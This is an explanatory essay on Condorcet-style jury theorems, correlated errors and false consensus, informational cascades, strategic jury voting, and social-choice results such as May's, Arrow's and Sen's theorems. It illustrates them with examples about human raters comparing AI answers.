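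Good average competence is not enough for the theorem to hold. In another of their examples, half of all problems are easy and half are difficult. Each voter is right about an easy problem with probability 0.99 and a difficult one with probability 0.49, so one voter is right 74% of the time. A group of 1,001 is almost certain to be right about the easy problems but is right about only 26% of the difficult ones. Overall, it is right about 63% of the time, less often than a single voter. As the group grows further, its accuracy falls towards 50%.

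### What survives with weaker premises

Dietrich and Spiekermann's replacement, the competence-sensitive jury theorem, still assumes that votes are independent once their common causes are fixed. It requires only that voters be competent more often than incompetent, a condition they call "tendency to competence". More exactly, for every ε above zero, a competence of 1/2 + ε must be at least as probable as a competence of 1/2 − ε. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as probable as 0.3. All voters must still be equally competent on any given problem.

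Under these premises, larger groups are still more reliable, but even very large ones can be wrong. As a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that competence is above 1/2, plus half the probability that it is exactly 1/2. In the jury example, that limit is 80%.

The same example shows why larger groups still do better. Moving from one juror to eleven raises the chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 92% when the evidence is sound, and lowers it from 30% to 8% when the evidence is misleading. Both changes are 22 percentage points, but sound evidence is four times as common. The economists who are right 99% or 49% of the time fail the new condition because their competence is 0.49 half the time and never 0.51, so no matching gain offsets their losses on the difficult problems.

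On this theorem, adding voters can bring a group closer to the ceiling on its accuracy, while better evidence or judgement can raise that ceiling. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore see a larger role for education and discussion than Condorcet's version suggests. The new theorem holds common causes fixed, including discussion, so the effect of discussion depends on whether it makes voters more competent. Discussion would seem harmful if votes had to be independent across all cases, because it gives voters more causes in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, discussion usually does make voters more competent, though a group can also spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

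Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that we can know a group has a tendency to competence without knowing exact competence levels. We need only know that some probabilities are at least as large as others. They also argue that systematic incompetence is unstable, because a voter who discovers that he is usually wrong can simply reverse his judgements. This is reassuring about economists, who eventually find out whether there was a recession, but much less so where nobody ever learns the right answer and voters therefore have no reason to reverse their judgements. Competence also depends on which cases reach the group. If guilty pleas remove most of the clear cases from a court, its jurors may face more misleading evidence than their record in clear cases would suggest.

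Equal competence is also a demanding assumption. Suppose an expert with a competence of 0.9 forms a panel with two amateurs whose competence is 0.6, and all three are independent. Their majority is right with probability 0.792, so the expert would do better alone. When voters are independent and their competences are known, the best rule for choosing between two equally likely options weights each vote by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's competence. The expert's weight is about 2.2 and each amateur's is about 0.4, so it would take six amateurs to outvote her. A voter with a competence below 1/2 gets a negative weight, so his vote for A counts as evidence for B. A simple majority vote ignores these differences, which is sensible when nobody can reliably tell who the experts are.

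### More than two options

When a decision has more than two possible answers, a voter who is right 40% of the time may still do better than chance. List and Goodin extend Condorcet's result to plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, even without a majority. They assume that one option is correct, that voters are independent, and that each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

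Suppose each voter chooses among five options, picking the correct one with probability 0.35, one of the wrong ones with probability 0.2 and each of the other three with probability 0.15. The correct option wins outright with probability 0.506 among 11 voters and 0.974 among 101. Most votes in such a group are wrong, but they are spread over several options. Thinner margins require much larger groups. With three options and probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct option wins outright less than half the time even among 1,001 voters.

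The result fails if errors are concentrated on one wrong option. If voters choose the correct answer with probability 0.4 and a popular misconception with probability 0.45, a large enough group will almost certainly choose the misconception. The earlier worries about shared evidence also apply here and are a good reason to expect errors to cluster.

List and Goodin also compare plurality voting with rules that use each voter's full ranking. With 51 voters and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, plurality voting selects the correct option 66.6% of the time. Choosing the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote does so 74.0% of the time, though there isn't always such an option. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, does so 76.0% of the time. These figures depend on how List and Goodin assume voters rank the remaining options. In most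 of their examples the differences are smaller, and they conclude that a reasonably large group can choose among the standard rules on other grounds, such as fairness or simplicity.

### Do questions of value have correct answers?

Every version of the theorem needs an answer that is correct independently of the vote, because otherwise "competence" has no meaning. The safe dose of a painkiller is one such answer. Whether an AI system should recommend doses at all depends partly on facts, such as how often people misread the advice, but also on how to weigh people's safety against their freedom to decide. Duncan Black, the economist who rediscovered the theorem in the twentieth century, dismissed the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness.

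Moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independent of anyone's opinion, can accept the theorem's assumption that there is a correct answer for voters to find. Hawthorne argues in *Voting in Search of the Public Good* that ballots are at least sometimes meant to identify which policy would best promote the public good. Estlund notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that whether ordinary citizens would be good at finding the correct answer is a separate worry. A realist who thinks that most people in a slave-owning society were wrong about slavery has reason to expect a larger vote there to be less reliable.

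The theorem does not require moral realism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a standard that people have constructed is enough if it exists before the vote. Suppose the members of a club wrote a code of conduct last year and must now decide whether a member has broken it. They can misread the code even though they wrote it, so their votes can be right or wrong. A vote to adopt a *new* code can't be right or wrong in this way unless some earlier standard determines which code would be better.

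Subjectivists may reply that what is good depends on the person, so there is no single fact for all voters to find. In another version of the theorem, each voter tries to judge what is good for himself or herself. Suppose a new harbour would be good for 60 of 100 citizens and bad for the other 40, and each citizen judges his or her own interest correctly with probability 0.8. On average, the harbour will get 48 votes from those it would benefit and 8 mistaken votes from those it would harm, a total of 56, so the vote will usually go the way that is good for most people. It would do so more reliably in a larger city with the same proportions.

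This version depends heavily on voters being equally competent. If the 60 who would benefit are right about their interests only 60% of the time, and the other 40 are right 90% of the time, the harbour gets 36 votes from the first group and 4 from the second, and loses. Even a perfectly informed vote wouldn't measure how much each citizen has at stake. Some subjectivists would add that people can't be mistaken about what they want. If so, a vote on what people want is bound to reveal the majority's wishes, and the theorem isn't needed to show this.

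For pure proceduralists, as List and Goodin describe them, an outcome is right *because* it came from the right procedure, and there is no further truth for the procedure to find. They can still support majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, it is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters change their minds in an option's favour. These properties are reasons to follow a majority's decision, but they give the minority no reason to think it was mistaken.

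### Voting on what is good and voting on what one wants

Even if a question of value has a correct answer, the theorem applies only if people's votes are attempts to find it. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen, quoted by List and Goodin, distinguishes votes that express beliefs about the correct policy from votes that express personal preferences. The wording of a question can encourage either. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union invites them to report a preference, whereas asking whether membership is "better for the UK" invites a judgement. The 2016 referendum asked whether the United Kingdom "should" remain or leave, which voters could interpret in either sense.

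When voters interpret a question differently, the total can be hard to interpret. Suppose a new harbour would be best for a city of 100 people, but only 40 of them would personally gain from it. If everyone votes on what is best for the city, and each has a 0.7 chance of judging correctly, the harbour gets 70 votes on average. If everyone votes accurately on self-interest, it gets 40. If half of those who would gain and half of those who wouldn't vote on what is best for the city, while the rest vote on self-interest, the average is 35 + 20 = 55, which is neither the number who think the harbour is best for the city nor the number who would gain from it.

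A developer who asks raters which of two answers they *prefer* risks the same mixture. If the raters are all reporting their own tastes, then by the law of large numbers, asking 10,000 representative raters instead of 100 gives a much better estimate of how many people like answer A, but not of whether A is the better answer.

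## Can unanimous agreement be weaker evidence than a split vote?

Unanimous agreement can be weaker evidence than a split vote if a shared influence may have made everyone agree regardless of the merits. That explanation becomes more likely as more people agree, and a single dissenting vote can sometimes rule it out.

### A small chance of a shared influence

Suppose several judges compare answers A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Normally each judge picks the better answer with probability 0.7, independently of the others. But there is a 1% chance that a shared influence makes all of them choose A whatever is true, perhaps because the button for B is broken. With *n* judges, the probability of a unanimous vote for A is

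- 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.7^*n* if A is better
- 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3^*n* if B is better

The likelihood ratio for A is the first divided by the second. If the button could never break, the ratio would be (7/3)^*n*. If one judge votes for B, the button must be working, so each vote for A multiplies the ratio by 7/3 and the vote for B divides it by 7/3.

| Judges | All choose A, button may be broken | All choose A, button always works | All but one choose A |
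|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 69.2 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 4,784 | 879 |
| 20 | 1.1 | about 23 million | about 4.2 million |

The ratio in the second column rises at first because honest judges are much less likely to be unanimously wrong than unanimously right. Going from three judges to five cuts the probability of a unanimous vote for A from 35% to 18% if A is better, and from 3.7% to 1.2% if B is better. Adding more judges barely lowers the probability if B is better, because the broken button keeps it above 1%. If A is better, the probability keeps falling, since even good judges rarely all get a question right, and it reaches 3.8% with ten judges and 1.1% with twenty. With twenty judges, a unanimous vote for A is almost as likely when A is worse as when it is better.

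Unanimous votes also raise the probability that the button is broken, from 1% at the start to 11% after five votes, 42% after ten and 96% after twenty. With ten judges, even a six-to-four vote is better evidence for A than a ten-to-nothing vote, because its ratio is 5.4.

Unanimity is less suspicious when the question is easy. If each of ten judges is right 99% of the time, we should expect all ten to agree, and a unanimous vote for A is about 90 times as likely when A is better as when B is better. Adding more judges can't raise this ratio above 100, because the broken button produces a unanimous vote for A at least 1% of the time when B is better.

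### Witnesses who all pick the same man

A real influence may sway most people without swaying all of them. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this case with an imaginary Roman pot from either Britain or Italy. A test for British clay is right 70% of the time, but in 1% of pots the potter added the substance that the test detects, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they came from. If every test is positive, the probability that the pot is British rises up to the fifth test, then falls back towards 50% with each further test.

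With these figures, eight positives out of ten tests is the strongest result, with a likelihood ratio of about 69. The ratio falls to about 31 for nine positives and to 9 for ten. Unlike a single vote for B in the broken-button example, a single negative result isn't conclusive, but two make it very likely that the pot is normal.

Gunn and colleagues then apply the same model to identity parades, in which a witness looks for the culprit among six people. They take their error rates from an earlier experiment with a staged crime, in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when he was present. When he was absent, 80% still picked someone, so an innocent suspect in a fair parade of six has about a 13% chance of being picked. They also assume that 1% of parades are biased, for example because only the suspect matches the description, and that witnesses at a biased parade pick the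 suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

If half of all suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52% with thirteen. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three. The 90% figure and the rates of bias are assumptions, but Gunn and colleagues suspect that more than 1% of real parades are biased.

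Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law. In most capital cases, 23 judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, heard the evidence, and if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. The Talmud's explanation is that the court had to delay sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues model the court using error rates from research on modern juries, again with a 1% chance of bias. In this model, the probability of guilt is about 99% when 20 judges vote to convict, 79% when 22 do, and 59% when all 23 do. So the rule excluded the least reliable convictions but still allowed some doubtful ones. The model leaves out discussion among the judges, so the exact percentages mean little.

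The decline depends on the assumption that witnesses at a biased parade are as likely to choose an innocent suspect as a guilty one. If they were even slightly more likely to choose a guilty one, the probability of guilt would fall at first and then rise towards certainty, though this might take a great many witnesses.

### Cascades

Agreement can also be weak evidence when people watch each other choose. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how a long line of sensible people can all choose the same thing on almost no evidence. Suppose people choose between A and B one at a time. Each has a private hint that points to the better option with probability 0.7, and can see the earlier choices but not the hints behind them.

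1. The first person's hint favours A, so she chooses A.
2. The second person can infer her hint from her choice. If his own hint favours A, he chooses A. If it favours B, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he chooses A.
3. The third person sees two choices of A. If her hint favours B, it cancels the first person's hint, but the second person's choice is still some evidence for A. She therefore chooses A whatever her hint.
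4. The fourth person realises that the third would have chosen A anyway, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. It begins when people do best to follow those ahead of them, whatever their own information. Each person in the line chooses sensibly and isn't trying to fit in, but all the evidence comes from the first two people. A hundred choices of A in a row have a likelihood ratio of about 3.1, compared with 12.7 for three people who chose A independently. About a quarter of these lines settle on the worse option, so the hundredth person does only slightly better than someone relying on a private hint that is wrong 30% of the time.

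A cascade is also easy to break. If someone publishes a test that favours B and is right 80% of the time, it outweighs everything the hundred choices revealed. The next person then has a reason to use her own hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why a fashion that everyone follows can collapse after a small piece of news.

### Estimates after people see each other's answers

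Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011) tested how much influence it takes to distort a group's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing about the others' answers. The students earned money only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform.

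The first answers were quite accurate when combined using the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large guesses. For the number of murders, the geometric mean was 174, close to the true figure of 198, while a few huge guesses raised the ordinary average to 838. Across all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer 77% of the time.

When students saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues also measured how close the truth was to the middle of the 12 answers, on a scale from 0 (outside their range) to 6 (between the two middle answers). Seeing other answers lowered this score by about one point, but the students became more confident than those who had answered alone.

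Suppose the true figure is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 110. They see each other's answers and change their guesses to 85, 90 and 95. The average is still 90, but the guesses now look much more precise, and their range no longer includes the true figure.

In this example nobody has moved further from the truth, and two people have moved closer. The psychologist Simon Farrell raised this point about the experiment in a published letter, observing that information from others had improved individual answers. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed and explained why with an identity about squared errors:

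average individual error = error of the group's average + spread of the answers

If the group's error stays the same while the spread shrinks, the average person must become more accurate. Both sides were therefore right, because influence helped the typical student but misled an outsider who took the narrow range as a sign that the group was reliable.

Later work challenged the broader suggestion that influence harms a crowd. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, had people answer privately and then revise their answers in networks of 40, while a control group revised alone. In networks where no one had outsized influence, seeing others' answers reliably made the group more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four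 experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depended on how the first answers were distributed. When the answers were spread fairly evenly around a centre, groups did better if everyone had equal influence. When most answers were low and a few were enormous, groups did better if influence was unequal, partly because a few extreme guesses can badly skew a simple average.

Lorenz's finding therefore doesn't justify a general ban on showing people each other's answers. But even when the exchange improves the average, the closer agreement afterwards makes the group seem to have more independent evidence than it does. These experiments asked about quantities with a true value. Lorenz and colleagues presume that people herd more when there is no correct answer, but they did not test this.

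The problem would be worse if people couldn't recognise it. Yousif, Aboody and Keil reported in 2019 that people fail to distinguish a true consensus from a false one. That claim is uncertain, because FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat the study.

### When a jury must be unanimous

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a unanimous verdict can fail to protect the innocent when jurors think about when their votes matter. The common view that it does protect them assumes that jurors vote honestly. If 11 jurors did so, and each had a 70% chance of judging correctly, fewer than two innocent defendants in a million would be convicted, but 98% of guilty defendants would go free.

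Suppose a juror thinks the defendant is innocent. If any other juror votes to acquit, the defendant goes free whatever she does, so her vote matters only if the other ten all vote guilty. But if ten honest jurors think he is guilty, their combined evidence outweighs hers by about 2,000 to 1, assuming their judgements are independent. She should therefore want a conviction in the only case where her vote makes a difference, so she votes guilty even though she thinks he is innocent.

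Her reasoning assumes that the others are voting honestly, so it would undermine itself if everyone always followed it. The more often jurors vote guilty against their own judgement, the less a guilty vote reveals. In equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing how she votes, those who think the defendant is innocent sometimes vote guilty and sometimes don't. With 11 jurors they vote guilty about 81% of the time, assuming that half of all defendants are guilty and that jurors consider the two kinds of error equally bad. On those assumptions the model gives these error rates:

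| Jurors | Innocent convicted, unanimity rule | Guilty acquitted, unanimity rule | Each kind of error, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% | 22% |
| 11 | 21% | 48% | 8% |
| Very many | 23% | 47% | close to 0% |

*Convicting the Innocent* shows that a larger jury can convict more innocent people when the verdict must be unanimous. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the same model, uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the fact that the risk of convicting an innocent defendant never disappears, however many jurors there are. A unanimous guilty verdict from 11 strategic jurors has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, barely more than the 2.3 for one honest juror's guilty vote.

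The rates depend heavily on how much jurors fear convicting the innocent. If they want to be 90% sure of guilt before convicting, the same 11-person jury convicts only about 0.5% of innocent defendants, but it acquits 86% of guilty ones.

Real jurors talk before they vote. If they all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, they have good reason to answer an informal poll honestly, and each can then vote on everybody's evidence. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds this kind of communication to the model, along with the possibility of a mistrial. If acquittal also has to be unanimous, one juror can block an acquittal as well as a conviction. A vote for guilt can then matter even when everyone else thinks the defendant is innocent, which removes much of the reason to vote against one's own judgement. With these changes, honest voting can be an equilibrium again, and unanimity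 becomes a defensible rule.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports an experiment with groups of three or six, some of which could deliberate. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the group verdicts did not match the model's predictions, and wrongful convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule.

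The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that voters may be unable or unwilling to reason so strategically, and that some care about voting honestly. In a large electorate, one vote almost never decides the result, so even a slight preference for honesty should outweigh strategic considerations. That argument is weaker for a small jury. A unanimity rule also doesn't guarantee a good discussion. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that it "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

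If jurors do pool their evidence honestly, the final vote may be unanimous only because they are now all judging the same evidence. The informal poll is then a better record of how many of them reached that view separately.

### How to test a unanimous result

The simplest precaution is to collect private answers before anyone sees what others think. Lorenz and colleagues recommend this, and Becker and colleagues did it in their experiment so they could compare people's first and revised answers. If 95 of 100 raters privately chose A at the start, they didn't reach agreement by copying each other. If only 55 did, and another 40 switched to A after seeing the tally, the later agreement adds much less evidence. A developer who keeps only the final answers can't tell these cases apart.

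Raters who answer privately can still be influenced by the same thing, such as a broken button or a misleading sentence. Questions with known answers can expose some of these shared influences. In the painkiller example, a developer could give raters pairs in which the more cautious-sounding answer contains a dangerous dose. If nearly all of them still choose it, their agreement on other pairs is poor evidence about safety. Rare failures are hard to find with random questions, though. If 1% of questions produce a false consensus, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and it takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Testing the features that seem likely to mislead people is more efficient.

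Another check is to remove the information that people are supposed to be using. Police could show a line-up to people who never saw the crime. In a fair line-up of six, about one in six of those who pick someone should pick the suspect. If most of them pick him, something about the line-up makes him stand out. Similarly, a developer could blank out the doses in the painkiller answers. If 95 of 100 new raters still choose A, the dose may have had little influence on the original vote.

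Confidence is a poor test of accuracy. The students in Lorenz's study became more confident without becoming collectively more accurate, and *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that a group's accuracy depended strongly on whether people tend to answer the question confidently but wrongly.

Gunn and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one when a wrong decision would have serious consequences. If raters usually pick the better of two similar answers 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a vote of 95 to 5 should almost never happen. If it does, either the pair is unusually easy or something has influenced most of the raters, and the developer should find out which before treating the vote as strong evidence.

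## What follows if a group must respect every unanimous preference?

A group often has to choose even when nobody can tell which option is better. It seems that the group should at least respect the preferences all its members share, and the unanimity principle requires only this. The principle settles little by itself, but economists found that it has surprisingly strong consequences when combined with other conditions that seem mild.

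### How seldom everyone agrees

Suppose ten people rank some options at random, so that each is as likely to prefer A to B as the reverse. All ten prefer A with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024, and all ten prefer B with the same probability, so the probability that they agree about the pair is only 1/512.

Real people don't rank options at random, but even when nearly everyone in a large group agrees, the group often isn't unanimous. If each of 100 raters has a 99% chance of preferring A, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them prefer it is only about 37%. In the painkiller example, 95 of 100 raters preferred the cautious answer and five disagreed, so the unanimity principle doesn't apply.

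### Why a veto protects the status quo

A group could change nothing until everyone agrees. This unanimity *rule* is much stricter than the unanimity principle, which applies only when everyone agrees, because the rule also forbids the group to act when people disagree.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock defended the unanimity rule by pointing to external costs, the losses a person suffers through other people's actions. A majority can impose such costs just as a polluter can. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they imagine many owners drilling into the same pool of oil. The owners have good reason to limit drilling together. But if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with modern equipment may have to accept limits that suit everyone else better, and only a veto protects her completely from that.

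A veto need not block every change that harms someone, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. Suppose a factory's smoke does £1,000 of damage to nearby houses, and a filter would cost the factory £600. The residents can pay the factory £800 to fit one, which leaves both sides £200 better off. If the smoke did only £400 of damage, no payment would satisfy both sides, and Buchanan and Tullock would conclude that the filter was not worth its cost. In *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, Munger and Vanberg (2021) explain that Buchanan insisted on actual payment and consent. He thought outsiders could only guess how much compensation would be enough.

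Buchanan and Tullock did not want unanimity for every decision, because bargaining is slow and anyone with a veto can hold out for a larger payment. They observe in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of reaching decisions mattered. They expected sensible people to accept majority votes on many matters. People choosing a constitution can't predict which side they will be on in later votes, so they might all agree to a rule under which each of them will sometimes lose.

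Critics reply that requiring unanimity favours the existing arrangement. Munger and Vanberg separate this into two complaints, that the rule treats options unequally and that it treats people unequally. Any rule that requires more than a simple majority for change has the same bias. They describe five voters who need a two-thirds majority to replace the status quo. If three want the change and two do not, the status quo stays. It also stays if everyone's preferences are reversed, so that only two want the change. People who like the status quo therefore have more power than those who dislike it.

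The status quo also determines who pays. In the factory example, the residents had to pay £800 because the chimney was already smoking. If the factory had needed their consent to start, it would have fitted the filter at its own expense. In both cases the air ends up clean and everyone consents, but the residents are £800 richer in the second.

*The Limits of Consensual Decision* (Rae, 1975) gives a harsher example, in which a person with a veto can keep his twenty-seventh fur coat even if giving it up would feed someone else's sick child. Rae argues that a universal right of consent is impossible because leaving a policy in place is also a choice; the child's parents, for example, have not consented to the existing distribution of coats.

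Munger and Vanberg answer that anyone who rejects the special position of the status quo must offer another way to judge whether a change is legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any standard existed apart from agreement. The challenge is fair, but Buchanan faces a version of it too, because few existing arrangements ever had everyone's consent. If agreement is the only standard, it does not justify most of them either.

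### Majority rule with two options and with three

A group that wants to treat the status quo like any other option can use majority rule. In May's theorem, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats voters equally (anonymity), treats options equally (neutrality) and satisfies positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if A is tied or ahead and a voter moves towards A, A wins.

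The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option matters. If the numbers are equal, reversing everyone's preferences leaves the counts unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If A has more votes, there would be a tie if its surplus supporters abstained. When they vote for A instead, positive responsiveness makes A the winner. Majority rule also satisfies the unanimity principle, since an option that everyone prefers has a majority. A two-thirds rule fails neutrality, as the example with five voters showed.

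Majority rule runs into trouble when there are three options. Suppose Greta, Hugo and Iris rank three answers as follows:

- Greta: A, then B, then C
- Hugo: B, then C, then A
- Iris: C, then A, then B

Greta and Iris prefer A to B, Greta and Hugo prefer B to C, and Hugo and Iris prefer C to A. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. Condorcet described it in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). The unanimity principle can't break the cycle, because the three people do not all agree about any pair.

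Voting on two answers at a time produces a winner, but whoever sets the order of the votes can choose which answer wins. If the group starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B.

Such a sequence can even end with an answer that everyone thinks is worse than another. For example, there could be a fourth answer, D, that each person ranks immediately below C. If the group first votes on C against B, B wins. A then beats B, and D beats A, so the group adopts D even though all three people prefer C.

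### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a group ranking without such problems. The modern version of his theorem has five conditions, and each rule in the table's last column breaks exactly one of them.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule handles every possible preference profile | A majority rule that accepts only profiles without cycles |
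| Social ordering | The group ranking is complete and contains no cycles, though it may contain ties | Majority voting on each pair |
| Unanimity principle | If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B | A fixed ranking that ignores what people prefer |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of A and B depends on people's preferences only between A and B | The Borda count |
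| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail | Copying one person's ranking |

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all five. The usual proof relies on decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the group ranking agrees with them, whatever everyone else prefers. The unanimity principle makes the whole society decisive. The rest of the proof shows that any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive coalition, so some single person must be decisive.

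1. **Power over one pair spreads to every pair.** Suppose a coalition gets A above B even though everyone outside it prefers B to A. Let its members rank A first, B second and C third, and let the outsiders put B above both A and C. The group ranking must put A above B because the coalition prevails on that pair, and B above C because everyone agrees. It must therefore put A above C. The outsiders may rank A and C either way, and by independence no other preferences affect that pair. So the coalition always gets A above C. Similar steps extend its power to every other pair.
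2. **Every decisive coalition of two or more contains a smaller decisive coalition.** Divide the coalition into a left part and a right part. Let the left part rank the options A, B, C, the right part B, C, A, and everyone outside the coalition C, A, B. The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the group ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, the left part has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers A to C. Otherwise C is at least level with A, so B is above A, and only the right part wants that. In either case, one part has prevailed against everyone else on one pair, and by the previous step it is decisive on all of them.
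3. **Repeat the division.** Splitting the decisive coalition in half each time takes a society of a million people down to one person in about 20 steps. That person is a dictator.

The preferences in the second step form a Condorcet cycle, so Arrow's result shows that a difficulty Condorcet found in majority rule affects almost every rule. Unrestricted domain allows us to assume such preferences, and social ordering rules out a cyclic group ranking.

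Unanimity is essential here, because without it a society could rank the options by a fixed code, whatever its members wanted. But independence is the condition that critics most often question, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have offered surprisingly little to justify it. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, independence would require the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore how voters ranked either of them against Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. That information may be relevant, since a voter who ranks Nader between Gore and Bush perhaps sees a larger difference between the two than a voter who ranks them next to each other.

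### Ways round Arrow's theorem

A group can escape the theorem by using more information than rankings contain. Suppose Greta, Hugo and Iris give each answer a number for how much they value it:

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Hugo | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Iris | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Their rankings still form a cycle, but B has the highest total. Adding the points works only if a point means the same for each person. If we multiplied all of Iris's numbers by ten, they would describe her preferences equally well, but the totals would become 90, 89 and 103, and C would win. The economist Amartya Sen proved that measuring how strongly each person feels does not avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare those strengths between people. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense.

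Verbal grades require a weaker kind of comparison. If an odd number of people grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, the group can rank the options by their median grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that this method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades. But the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone. If one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", a result close to Arrow's original impossibility can return.

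A group can also avoid the problem when its members' preferences are not too varied. Suppose the options are answers with little caution, some caution or a lot. Everyone has a favourite amount and likes an answer less the further it is from that amount in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same scale, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The voters can disagree about which answer is best, as long as they judge the answers along one shared scale. There is some evidence that discussion can move people towards sharing a scale. But real answers differ in accuracy, tone and length, so a single scale may leave out much of what people care about.

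Accepting a less orderly group ranking does not help much. Suppose the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, so that A can tie with B, and B with C, while A ranks above C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that under Arrow's other conditions this produces an oligarchy. The group must adopt any preference that all the oligarchs share, and each oligarch can block any preference opposed to his own. If everyone is an oligarch, nobody has special power, but the problem of vetoes returns, because the group ranks one option above another only when no one objects.

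A group can also use a lottery, such as drawing one voter at random and adopting that person's ranking. In the Condorcet cycle, this would give A, B and C an equal chance. The method respects unanimous preferences, because if everyone prefers A to B, so does whoever is drawn. Everyone has an equal chance of being drawn, so nobody is a permanent dictator. But one person still decides each time, which can rule out a sensible compromise. If 50 people put A first, 50 put B first, and all 100 rank C a close second, C can never win.

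### Unanimity against personal rights

In 1970, Sen found a different problem with the unanimity principle. His example concerns a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. The possible outcomes are that the prude reads it, the lewd man reads it, or nobody does.

- The prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. He ranks the outcomes: nobody, prude, lewd man.
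- The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because the shock would do him good. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than see it go to waste. He ranks the outcomes: prude, lewd man, nobody.

If what people read is their own business, the prude should have the final say between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He prefers that nobody read it, so "nobody" ranks above "prude". The lewd man should have the same say over his own reading, and he prefers to read it, so "lewd man" ranks above "nobody". But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so the unanimity principle ranks "prude" above "lewd man". These rankings form a cycle, so every outcome violates either somebody's right or the unanimity principle.

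Sen proved more generally that no rule that handles every preference profile can both satisfy the unanimity principle and give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options. Mishra (2023) points out in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that the proof does not assume independence or a transitive group ranking, so dropping those conditions does not avoid the result.

Sen responded by limiting the unanimity principle. The two men agree only because each has preferences about what the other reads, and Sen thought that people who respect one another's rights may not want all such preferences to count. But somebody then has to decide which preferences are too meddlesome to count, and a list of rankings doesn't include people's motives.

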